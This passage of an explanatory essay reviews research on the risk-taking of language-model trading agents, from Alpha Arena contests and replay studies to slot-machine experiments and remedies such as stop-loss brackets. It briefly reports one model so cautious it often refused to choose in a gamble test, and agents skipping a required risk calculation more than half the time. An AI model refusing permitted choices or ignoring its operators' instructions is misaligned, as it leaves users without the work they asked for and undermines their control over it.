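Qwen3 Max, which took the largest positions, was also the only one of the six models that ran without extended reasoning. Nof1 set the others to their highest reasoning level. The contest therefore cannot show whether the larger positions were due to the model itself or to the lack of extended reasoning.

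Nof1 says the differences in behaviour recurred across several runs before the launch, which is some evidence that they reflect traits of the models. It also acknowledges that the models' rankings changed from run to run, and it gives no figures for either claim.

### Stocks and currencies

Season 1.5 began on 19 November 2025 and moved to US stocks. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes four contests with different instructions. New Baseline gave the models news and memory, Monk Mode stressed protecting capital, Situational Awareness showed each model its rank and its rivals' results, and Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade. Eight models entered all four contests, each with $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000.

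The language-model agents lost about a third of their money in two weeks, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 had the best result, making 158 trades in the contest that displayed the rankings, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude mostly wanted to buy, Gemini had no problem going short, and Qwen was comfortable with high leverage. All three descriptions match Season 1, although the market and the prompts had changed. This is the best evidence from Alpha Arena that models have lasting traits, but it consists of one organiser's impressions of both seasons and includes no leverage figures.

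The four contests could have been a good way to separate the model's effect on risk-taking from the prompt's. If Qwen used the most leverage in both New Baseline and Monk Mode, its risk appetite would have persisted despite a direct request for caution. Max Leverage is less useful because it leaves models little choice about leverage. But each model had only one account per contest, so nobody could distinguish its particular reaction to a prompt from an unusual run.

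A separate trial at the University of Hong Kong began in April 2026. The business school's *Testing AI in the Real World* covers six weeks in which ten agents traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index. Each agent started with $100,000 and the same tools and leverage settings, and the researchers prescribed no strategy. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns. GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low, which limited both its gains and its swings. Kimi K2.5 managed risk more carefully than most. The school's announcement describes exposure only in these general terms, and it names Qwen as the winner in one place and Kimi in another.

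Some models' risk-taking was more consistent across these trials than others'. OpenAI's models were at the cautious end on Hyperliquid, in the Crystal Ball game and in Hong Kong. Gemini 2.5 Pro took small positions on Hyperliquid but bet more than the average person in the Crystal Ball game. If it has a fixed appetite for risk, differences between settings can easily obscure it.

### Steady exposure, shifting returns

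Wang provides much better evidence, because the study has 91 runs by six models in three markets. The table shows average market beta and total return for the runs in which company names and dates were hidden.

| Model | Beta 2020 | Beta 2022 | Beta 2026 | Return 2020 | Return 2022 | Return 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.70 | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
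| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.59 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 1 | 1 | 1 | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

The same three models had the highest betas in all three periods. If the rankings were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 400. Rankings by return were much less consistent. Haiku 5.5 came first in 2022, when low exposure helped in a falling market, and fifth in the other two periods.

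A leaderboard for any one of these years would therefore have reflected the market more than the models' skill. Wang split each return into the part that came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, and a remainder, called alpha, that could reflect good stock picking. Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

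The betas look like a trait of the models, with some qualifications. The three Claude models have only one run per period in the table, against three to six for the others. Exposure also varied widely within a run. In the 2020 crash, the agents cut their average share in stocks from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low. When Wang showed the models real company names and dates, beta rose by 0.21 on average, more than half the 2026 gap between Gemini and Luna.

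Risk appetite also seems to depend on the specific model version rather than the brand. Haiku 5.5 had less than half the beta of Haiku 4.5 in every period, though both come from the same company.

### The same decision, repeated

In June 2026, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations that their trading agents had faced over seven days, giving Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models the same market conditions. They scored each choice by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best result available. The three models' average regret was between 2.63% and 2.64%, far too close to distinguish them.

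The result does not show that the models have the same appetite for risk, because the score measures the quality of choices and not the size of stakes. It may also be weak evidence about quality, because models with no skill at a task will tie on it. When the researchers removed the option to stay out of the market, all three models' picks ranked about halfway between best and worst, as random picks would.

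The models also differed in how consistently they chose trades. In 280 cases where the model had to trade, the researchers gave each model the same situation three times. Claude changed its coin or direction in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%, about as often as if they had picked at random among three to five equally attractive trades each time.

A model that switches between trades could still have a stable appetite for risk, since it might go long on bitcoin once and short on ether the next time with the same leverage. But its profit in a single contest would be close to random. Switching trades had no measurable cost in the replay, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to follow its instructions, because several trades may fit the same broad strategy.

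*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) suggests that models are steadier when they design a strategy than when they pick individual trades. It gave each model 633 queries and ran each query five times. Results typically varied about a tenth as much between runs as between queries. The average volatility of the strategies was 16.6% for GPT-5.2 and 19.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and for each model it varied by about 16 percentage points from query to query. Over 633 queries, the 2.6-point gap between the two averages is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the effect of what the user asked for.

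### Risk attitudes outside trading

If risk appetite is a general trait, it should also appear in tasks unrelated to markets. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models and 100 people on steering a drone through wind, assigning urgency levels to patients, and investing a portfolio. Each participant rated the danger of the situation from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers considered participants bolder if they made riskier decisions at the same perceived level of danger.

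Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the models look more consistent than they were, but five models would still be very unlikely to keep the same order by chance, even if any one of the six could be dropped.

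Part of the stable trait may be a habit in how a model uses the danger scale, much like Qwen's high confidence scores in Alpha Arena. If two models always made the same decisions but one rated every situation as more dangerous, that model would count as bolder in all three tasks under Sun and colleagues' method.

Gambles with stated odds avoid this problem. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger one, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answer however the researchers phrased or ordered the question. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and much less stable. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable, but its figures measure variation, and Opus 5 has the most.)

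Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newer models are stable because they calculate the gamble's average payoff and compare it with the sure amount. That would make them risk neutral. Risk neutrality is sensible for a $10 bet, but an agent that applied it to a whole account would stake everything on every favourable bet, a strategy that Kelly showed leads to ruin.

The models became more careful as the amounts grew. In one experiment, a gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payout. When the average was $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure payment about 24% below the average instead of the gamble, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15% below, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8% below. If the gamble were an investor's entire wealth, a Kelly bettor would accept 13% less than the average, and an investor with risk aversion of 2 would accept 25% less. On that assumption,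 Sonnet 5 is close to the low end of the range of risk aversion that Elm Wealth considers typical, and GPT-5.6 Sol takes more risk than a Kelly bettor would.

This reverses the order in trading, where OpenAI's models tended to be the cautious ones. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the model versions differ, but they are a good reason not to choose a trading model by its answers to lottery questions. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves warn that such answers may not predict what an agent does.

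Some models were also more risk-averse with a person's money than with their own. In a game with tokens, Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.6 when it played for itself and 7.8 when it played for a person. Opus 5 valued it at 9.1 and 8.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol valued it the same in both cases.

### How training changes risk attitudes

Developers can train a model to take more or less risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two targets. One was nearly risk neutral, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0001, and the other was 45 times as averse, at 0.0045. On new choices of the same kind, the two versions had coefficients of 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the targets. But the choices were from set menus of investments, a very different task from running a leveraged account for weeks.

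Prompts can also move risk attitudes in both directions. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), which used a scale of risk-seeking, models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 scored in the mid to high 20s with a plain prompt, in the low 20s with a cautious one, and between 30 and 45 with an aggressive one. Further training produced steadier shifts than prompting. The reasoning models responded less predictably to the prompts. The models tested are all old by now, so newer ones may behave differently.

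Risk attitudes also change between models when no developer has announced an attempt to change them. In Mikaelson and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 valued a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure is about what a risk-neutral model would score, because the sure amounts were in whole tokens. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5 remained risk averse, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Better models therefore do not always take more risk. The developer's training choices probably matter, although the test cannot show which ones.

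### Separating a trait from luck

Wang's repeated runs show that a single contest is weak evidence. When only the random seed changed, a model's returns differed between two runs by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Those 5.2 points imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8.7 points between two models, a researcher would need about five runs of each, or about 37 of each for a gap of 3 points. More runs only average out the randomness in the models' answers. All the runs in a period use the same prices, so a model that happens to suit a rising market will look good in every one of them, and only testing in more markets can correct for that.

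Barton and colleagues recommend comparing identical agents before comparing different ones. In their fleet, groups with the same prompt template ended about $3,500 apart. Shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes made the difference between a loss of $88 and a profit of $21. A gap between two models therefore means little unless it is clearly larger than the gap between two copies of one model.

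To test whether risk appetite is a trait, researchers could give several models the same account and reasoning level, with no advice about size or confidence. They would run each combination of model, prompt and market several times and record the effective leverage and planned loss on every trade. The hardest part of the test would be using the first few markets to predict which models will take the most risk in a market they haven't traded. Wang's betas suggest such predictions would often succeed while the prompt stays the same, but the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests they could fail badly when the prompt and the task change together.

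## What happens when a model chooses its own stakes and goals

The agents in Alpha Arena and KellyBench chose their own stakes, so neither test shows how they would have done with stakes set for them. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison with a slot machine. Models went broke far more often when they could choose how much to bet. An expanded version for NeurIPS 2026 adds controls that help explain why.

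### The slot machine

Each game started with $100. In every round the model could either bet or stop and keep its balance. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average (0.3 × $3). The Kelly stake for this bet is zero, and a player who wants to keep as much money as possible should stop before the first round.

Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini) and two small open ones, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered.

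The basic prompt described a casino and gave the current balance and recent results. The researchers added every combination of five sentences to it, making 32 prompts. One sentence told the model to set itself a target amount, and another told it to maximize its reward. The other three hinted at a hidden pattern, stated the payout and stated the odds. Each model played 50 games with each prompt and each type of stake, or 3,200 games in all.

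### Three measures of reckless betting

The 2025 version of the paper defines three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

betting aggression = average of (bet / balance before the bet)

loss chasing = losses followed by a larger bet / losses followed by any bet

extreme betting = bets of at least half the balance / all bets.

Here is an invented game on the same machine:

| Round | Balance | Bet | Share of balance | Result |
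|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 10% | loss |
| 2 | $90 | $18 | 20% | loss |
| 3 | $72 | $36 | 50% | win |
| 4 | $144 | $36 | 25% | loss |
| 5 | $108 | $54 | 50% | loss |
| 6 | $54 | $54 | 100% | loss |

The bets took an average of 42.5% of the balance, so betting aggression is 0.425. The model bet again after four losses and raised its bet after three of them, so loss chasing is 0.75. Three of the six bets took at least half the balance, so extreme betting is 0.5.

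The loss-chasing formula misses the last bet, which doubles the share of the remaining money at risk, because the amount is the same $54 as the bet before. Measuring bets as a share of the balance would show this player chasing losses four times out of four, but it would also count a player who kept betting a fixed $10 as chasing.

Lee and colleagues combined the measures into an "irrationality index", with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The invented game scores 0.545, and the highest average among the four commercial models was 0.265, for Gemini with free stakes. The index correlated strongly with bankruptcy, but this is partly arithmetic, since anyone who keeps staking half their money will soon run out.

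The word "addiction" in the title refers to this pattern of betting. Psychiatrists treat loss chasing as a sign of gambling disorder in people, but the measures here cover only what a model staked, so they are not evidence that it craves anything.

### Free stakes and longer games

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 | Bankrupt, free stakes | Rounds, fixed | Rounds, free | Average free bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
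| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.80 |

Letting models choose their own stakes raised every model's bankruptcy rate. However, most of the games with fixed stakes ended before bankruptcy was possible. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models with fixed stakes stopped after nine rounds or fewer on average.

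A player who bet $10 every round and never stopped would be broke by round 28 in about 28% of games. When Claude could choose its stakes, it played about 28 rounds on average and went broke in 20.5% of its games. Claude's failure to stop playing is therefore enough to explain its bankruptcies, without unusually large bets. Llama played about as long but went broke in 72% of its games, so the size of its bets must have mattered too.

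Gemini's games, by contrast, were shorter when it could choose its own stakes, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came on a single large opening bet. Loss chasing cannot explain those 320, because Gemini had not yet lost a bet.

The prompt also had a large effect. When four of the models could choose their own stakes, their bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with the basic prompt to 59% with all five added sentences. When Lee and colleagues compared prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated both the payout and the odds led to slightly fewer bankruptcies. But with four additions, including both of those facts, the models still went bankrupt in 42% of games.

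### The same maximum bet

In the main experiment, a model with free stakes could bet ten times as much as one with fixed stakes. To remove that difference, Lee and colleagues tested three of the commercial models with maximum bets of $10, $30, $50 or $70. At each maximum, the model had to bet the full amount in one set of games and could bet less in the other. The prompt included all five extra sentences, and each condition had 50 games.

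With a maximum stake of $30, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 0% of games when stakes were fixed and 20% when it chose its own. The rates were 2% and 40% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 12% and 66% for Gemini. Bankruptcy was more common when models chose their own stakes in all 12 combinations of model and maximum stake, although two of the differences at $10 could be due to chance. In a larger run with GPT-4o-mini, using 1,600 games per condition, the differences were 11 to 18 percentage points.

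The results were very different with the basic prompt. Two of the three models never went broke at any maximum, with either kind of stake, and Gemini went broke less often with free stakes at two of the four maximums. Choosing their own stakes was therefore not enough to ruin these models, but it did ruin them when the prompt also encouraged them to play for a target, a bigger reward or a hidden pattern.

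A large fixed bet also discouraged GPT-4o-mini from playing. It declined 64% of the games with a fixed $70 bet, and it never bet again after losing. When it could choose the size of its bets, it played every game and went broke in 40% of them, even though its average bet was only $20.80.

When the maximum bet was $70, Gemini chose to play every game in both conditions, so a refusal to start cannot explain the difference in its results. With fixed stakes, it averaged 2.9 rounds and $188 in bets per game, and went broke in 20% of games. With free stakes, it made smaller bets but averaged 5.9 rounds and $282 in bets per game, and went broke in 62% of games.

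Lee and colleagues also counted only bankruptcies within the first $100 staked. The gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed stakes then shrank from 42 points to 14 for Gemini and from 53 to 5 for GPT-4.1-mini. Some narrowing is inevitable, because few players can lose everything that early. But bankruptcy was still more common with free stakes in all 24 comparisons of this kind, so the extra money staked probably accounts for much of the gap but not all.

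### Adding one freedom at a time

The most informative control used Llama alone and gave it more freedom in steps.

| What the model could do | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a fixed $70 stake or stop | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Name one stake for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Choose a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
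| Choose a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting a model choose its stake only once made little difference to how often it went bankrupt. Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could change the stake every round, even though its average bet fell slightly. The biggest change was that it always bet again after its first loss.

That persistence could produce most of the bankruptcies even if the bets never increased. A player who staked a third of the original $100 every round, and never stopped, would be broke by round 15 in 69% of games. Llama's bankruptcy rate was higher, at 85%, so escalating bets may also have contributed.

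Llama may have kept playing when it could revise its stake because it could bet less after a loss. With a fixed $70 stake, a player who loses once has $30 left, and the software stakes all of it on the next bet. Continuing is a much easier decision for a player who can drop to $5. But even when Llama couldn't revise its stake, it could choose a modest one at the start, and it still stopped after most first losses. Perhaps a prompt that asks for an amount every round makes an amount the most likely answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers one small model.

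The freedom to choose stakes and goals caused the harm here, and trading agents nearly always have it because the harness prompts them for a new decision every few minutes or hours.

### Chasing losses and chasing wins

In the 2025 version of the paper, the four commercial models raised their dollar bets after 14.5% of single wins and 22% of five-win streaks, but after only 7% to 10% of losing streaks. These figures understate how often the models bet a larger share of their balance after losing, because a loss leaves them less to bet with. When Llama chose its own stakes, the share of its balance that it bet tended to rise as the game went on, and it rose much more consistently than with fixed stakes.

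Some of the models' explanations sound like loss chasing. One GPT model wrote that a win "could help recover some of the losses", staked its remaining $80 and lost it. Five of the six models used phrases about recovering money more often when they could choose their own stakes. But that count relies on keywords, and nobody checked it against human readers' judgments. Some matches are harmless, such as when GPT-4.1-mini used the same language to justify a $5 bet.

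### Goals that move

Lee and colleagues studied goals in a second game, about investing. The version given to open models had three risky options: a 10% chance of 9 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. Each lost 10% on average, so a preference among them was purely about risk. A fourth option returned the money and ended the game.

In half the games, the prompt told the model to set its own target. The average bankruptcy rate across the six models was 18.7% without this instruction and 35.7% with it. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models, whose rates rose by 16 to 33 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma. The prompt listed the options in opposite orders for the commercial and open models, which might explain part of the difference between the two groups.

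A target is dangerous if the player refuses to stop before reaching it. Suppose someone with $100 plays until they have either $200 or nothing. If the game is fair or worse, their average final balance is at most $100, so they go broke at least half the time. With a target of $500, they go broke at least 80% of the time. The investment game was worse than fair. In one game, with $66 left and a $10 limit on each bet, Claude calculated that it still needed $34 to get back to $100. A model with no target would have had less reason to continue.

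Models given the goal instruction also raised their target during play in about 49% of games, a figure that includes loose phrases such as "reach $300". When only explicit goals are counted, the commercial models given the goal instruction alone raised their target in 37% of games. A target that rises whenever the player gets close to it no longer gives the player a reason to stop. In the slot-machine game, one GPT model with $260 set itself a target of $400, bet everything and won $780. It bet all $780 in the next round and went broke.

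The prompt included an instruction to have a goal, so the goals were the models' own only in a limited sense. Users give an agent a similar instruction when they ask it to double their money.

Results from the investment game also weaken the broader claim that letting a model choose its stakes causes ruin. The maximum bet had the largest influence on bankruptcy. With fixed stakes, raising the maximum from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5%. At the same maximum, letting the model choose its stakes mostly made games longer and did not sharply increase bankruptcy.

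### What the researchers found inside the models

Llama and Gemma have public weights, so Lee and colleagues could examine their activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The researchers used a simple statistical model to predict, from the activations at the moment of decision, what share of the balance Llama or Gemma would bet. In the slot-machine game, it explained 17% of the variation for Gemma and 11% for Llama after the researchers removed the effects of the balance and the round number. This shows that the activations contain information about the coming bet, but not that they cause it.

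To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the average activations before unusually small bets from the average before unusually large ones. They then added the resulting pattern, called a "direction", to the activations or removed it while the model was deciding. Adding it increased both models' bets more than adding random patterns of the same strength did. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

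Adding or removing the pattern that had predicted the bets left them about the same, so a tool that detects risky decisions from activations may be no use for preventing them. The differences between games that ended in bankruptcy and games the model chose to leave are also only correlations, since a model may leave because it is cautious or because it has just won.

The causal findings carried over only partly from one game to another. On Gemma, seven of ten planned tests came out as predicted, one short of the researchers' pass mark. On Llama, patterns from two of the three games moved bets in the wrong direction. These results are not enough to conclude that a larger model has a single adjustable setting for risk.

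### Newer models and better odds

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models released that year. At least one of the six, GPT-4o-mini, did worse than newer models on a related task. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), agents negotiated deals while paying running costs from a limited bankroll. GPT-4o-mini went broke in two of four sessions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 survived all of theirs. But that task mainly tests bargaining, and newer models can still fail badly when they choose their own stakes. Grady and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in three of its five KellyBench seasons.

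Poker results provide some evidence against loss chasing. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), several models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude model, bet less aggressively before the shared cards appeared when their chips were running down, while Gemini hardly changed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, showed almost no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent. That study tested single hypothetical decisions, however, and a long losing run might have a different effect.

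Other results are less reassuring. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's newer models gambled more often when the alternative was a certain loss, which is similar to the choice a losing trader faces. In a fishing game from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 stuck with its current goal more strongly than people did and filled fewer nets as a result. The problem with goals that Lee and colleagues found in small models may therefore persist in larger ones.

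All the games in the gambling study lose money on average, so continuing to play is always a mistake. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 one of three identities and let it choose its own bets on three slot machines with different odds, each of which paid double the stake. The "rich" player had $10,000 and instructions to preserve wealth, and it played for 1.1 rounds on average. The "poor" player had $50 and instructions to take calculated risks, and it played for 37.4 rounds on average, with a limit of 50. The three identities ranked in the same order on every machine. Wealth and instructions changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects, but their combined effect was far larger than that of the odds.

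GPT-4.1 did not raise its bets after losses. The poor player kept betting around $5 to $7, while the middle-income player bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses.

On one machine, betting more after losses would have been correct. The chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each consecutive loss, so the odds favoured the player after three losses in a row. Dubedy describes this machine as profitable for a patient player. But if a win resets the odds, a player who always bets the same amount wins only about 45% of rounds and loses roughly 10% of each stake on average. Profit then requires betting more after losing streaks, which would count as loss chasing under Lee and colleagues' formula. GPT-4.1 barely distinguished this machine from one with a constant 35% chance of winning.

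An agent can also go broke when a fixed rule sets its stakes. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* describes forecasters ruined by a fixed Kelly rule.

A better test of discretion would use Haghani and Dewey's coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. Leaving early would be an error with those odds, so a low bankruptcy rate could not come from simply refusing to play. Agents in one group would bet 20% of their balance on every toss, and agents in a second group would choose a new stake each time. If every agent also had to play the same number of tosses, any extra bankruptcies in the second group would have to come from the size of the bets.

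## What reduces oversized positions

People who study trading agents disagree about how to make them bet less. Elm Wealth thinks models can learn to size their bets from specific guidance, because they already know the theory. Barton and colleagues prefer to change the software that sends the orders, an approach they call "mechanism over exhortation". Both have evidence, but from different models and markets.

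### More reasoning, and a book about bet sizing

After testing standard models in the Crystal Ball game, Elm Wealth tried stronger versions: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Claude's average stock bet fell from 10.8x to 5.2x, and its average final wealth rose to $3.3 million. Gemini's stock bet rose from 11.7x to 14.6x, with a daily standard deviation of 53%. Its compound growth was about −6% a day by the earlier approximation, which would mean a loss of nearly 60% over 15 days. Its accounts actually lost 47% on average.

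Claude and Gemini each switched to a different model, so extra reasoning may not explain the changes in their bets. GPT-5 is the cleaner comparison because only its reasoning effort changed. More reasoning did not make its account safer. Its average stock bet fell slightly, from 6.9x to 6.1x, but its daily standard deviation rose from 19% to 27%. It may have bet more on the days when markets moved most, or paired stock and bond bets that won and lost together.

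Elm then told the stronger models and Grok's standard model to "read" *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White's book about investment sizing, before playing. The table shows each model's results without the book, then with it.

| Model | Mean stock bet | Mean bond bet | Daily standard deviation | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.2x → 1.7x | 3.8x → 1.1x | 19.5% → 4.8% | $3.34m → $1.37m |
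| GPT-5 | 6.1x → 1.1x | 5.3x → 1.0x | 27.0% → 4.1% | $2.76m → $1.20m |
| Gemini | 14.6x → 3.3x | 17.6x → 3.7x | 53.3% → 9.9% | $0.53m → $1.30m |
| Grok | 11.9x → 2.2x | 11.3x → 1.9x | 34.8% → 6.3% | $0.97m → $1.12m |

The models predicted market direction about as well as before, so nearly all the change came from smaller bets. Gemini and Grok went from losing money to making it. Claude and GPT-5 still made money but ended with less than half as much wealth as before, and Elm Wealth acknowledges that they may have become too cautious.

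Whether that caution was worthwhile depends on the investor. By the usual approximation, an investor with risk aversion of 3 values a daily return at its average minus one and a half times its variance. On that measure, the book raised the value of GPT-5's trading from −1.8% to about +1.1% a day but lowered the value of Claude Opus 4.7's from 4.0% to 1.9%. In hindsight, Claude was already betting about the right amount for this investor, and the book made its sizing worse.

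But Claude's Sharpe ratio of 0.50 a day was measured over only 15 days and may have been partly luck. If its true ratio was 0.3, the figure Elm assumed for its target, the book raised the value of Claude's trading from 0.2% to 1.1% a day.

The two best forecasters also took the least risk, the reverse of what the Merton rule recommends. The book seems to have made the models bet less without helping them match their bets to their skill. They may have had no good way to judge that skill, since the game gave them no track record to learn from.

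The authors tested their own book without a comparison group. A different finance book, or one sentence asking for small bets, might have worked just as well. Elm also does not explain whether it gave the models the text or relied on what they remembered from training. A fair test would give some models an unrelated book of the same length.

In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of betting research, but it did not help, perhaps because the main fault there was poor forecasting and not oversized bets. Claude also had to apply the advice over hundreds of steps, compared with 15 decisions in the Crystal Ball game.

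### Telling the model what to maximise

A single sentence of instruction can sometimes have much of the effect of a whole book. Lee and colleagues tested this on five of the models from their slot-machine experiment, with a maximum bet of $70 and 100 games per condition. They told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise expected value.

Without the instruction, models that chose their own stakes had an average bankruptcy rate 22.0 percentage points higher than models with fixed $70 stakes. The instruction cut that gap to 8.2 points. With free stakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, and Gemma's fell from 15% to zero. Llama's fell from 82% but was still 47% after it learned that it should not play. The two GPT models never went broke in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

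A prompt to maximise the final balance did not narrow the gap. A model can read that goal as a reason to keep playing for a big win, and many people who fund a trading agent would write something similar. The prompt that did narrow the gap set a different goal but also revealed the answer, so the experiment does not show that the words "expected value" made the difference.

Telling an agent to maximise expected value could be disastrous in a market where it has an edge, because that goal favours staking the whole balance on every bet. Long-run growth is a safer goal, although the KellyBench agents had that goal and several still went broke.

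Examples had less effect than instructions. Lee and colleagues showed models a sample game played either cautiously or with rising bets. Among six combinations of commercial model and betting rule, only Gemini with free stakes clearly responded to the examples. It went broke in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the one with rising bets. Part of that difference may come from an arithmetic error in the examples, which made the player who raised bets look more successful than it was.

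### Stating the distance to liquidation

Barton and colleagues tried to make agents consider the risk of each trade. Their prompts required agents to calculate and state, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents complied on 45% of entries, but their positions were no smaller. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others.

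Barton and colleagues call this their most consequential negative result for controlling agents through prompts. The requirement failed to solve the problem, but the result doesn't show that stating the distance to liquidation is useless or makes trading more dangerous, because the agents were not assigned at random to state it. An agent opening a 20x position has much more reason to mention liquidation than one opening a 2x position, and the researchers interpret the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. If so, the riskier trades would have had more liquidations anyway, and the statement could even have prevented a few.

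It is also odd that the two groups had such different liquidation rates when their positions were the same size. The stated positions may have been in more volatile coins, or the typical positions may have matched in size while the largest ones did not.

A better test would require the statement on a random half of entries and compare the two halves, including agents that ignored the request. The software could also calculate the distance itself, since agents skipped the calculation more than half the time.

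Other prompt changes may do better. In one of the group's comparisons, a prompt that urged restraint without giving numbers scored 0.52 points higher, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.97. The group considers this result provisional because it has retracted similar ones before.

### Stops and targets attached to the order

The best-supported remedy from the same fleet is a bracket, a pair of exit orders consisting of a stop and a target. For a long position opened at $100, the stop sells at $98 and the target at $104. On a $5,000 position, the stop limits the planned loss to $100. Without the stop, liquidation at 5x leverage with isolated margin would cost close to the full $1,000 deposit.

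Barton and colleagues compared how the 6,400 closed positions did with how they would have done under this rule. The bracket improved the average result by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an interval of 21 to 57. The 205 positions that ended in liquidation improved by an average of 717 basis points, which accounts for 23 of the 39 points when averaged over all 6,400 positions. The other 16 came from ordinary positions, where the bracket took profits that agents often lost. Of the positions that had been at least 3% ahead within a day, 49% still closed at a loss.

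The bracket did not make the fleet profitable. Of the 16 exit rules that the group tested, 11 clearly improved results, but even the best lost 9.5 basis points per position. That is about what one would expect from traders with no edge. If a price moves randomly without a trend, it reaches the 4% target before the 2% stop one third of the time. The average result is then

(1/3 × 4%) − (2/3 × 2%) = 0.

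Opening and closing a position costs 11 basis points at the fleet's standard fee of 5.5 per side, so a trader with no edge would lose about that much. The bracket removed most of the losses from bad exits, and the fleet's remaining loss was roughly the cost of trading.

When the group widened the stops on the most volatile quarter of coin positions so that ordinary price movements wouldn't close them, results got worse by 69 basis points. A wider stop on a position of the same size also means a larger planned loss, so a trader who widens the stop should shrink the position to match.

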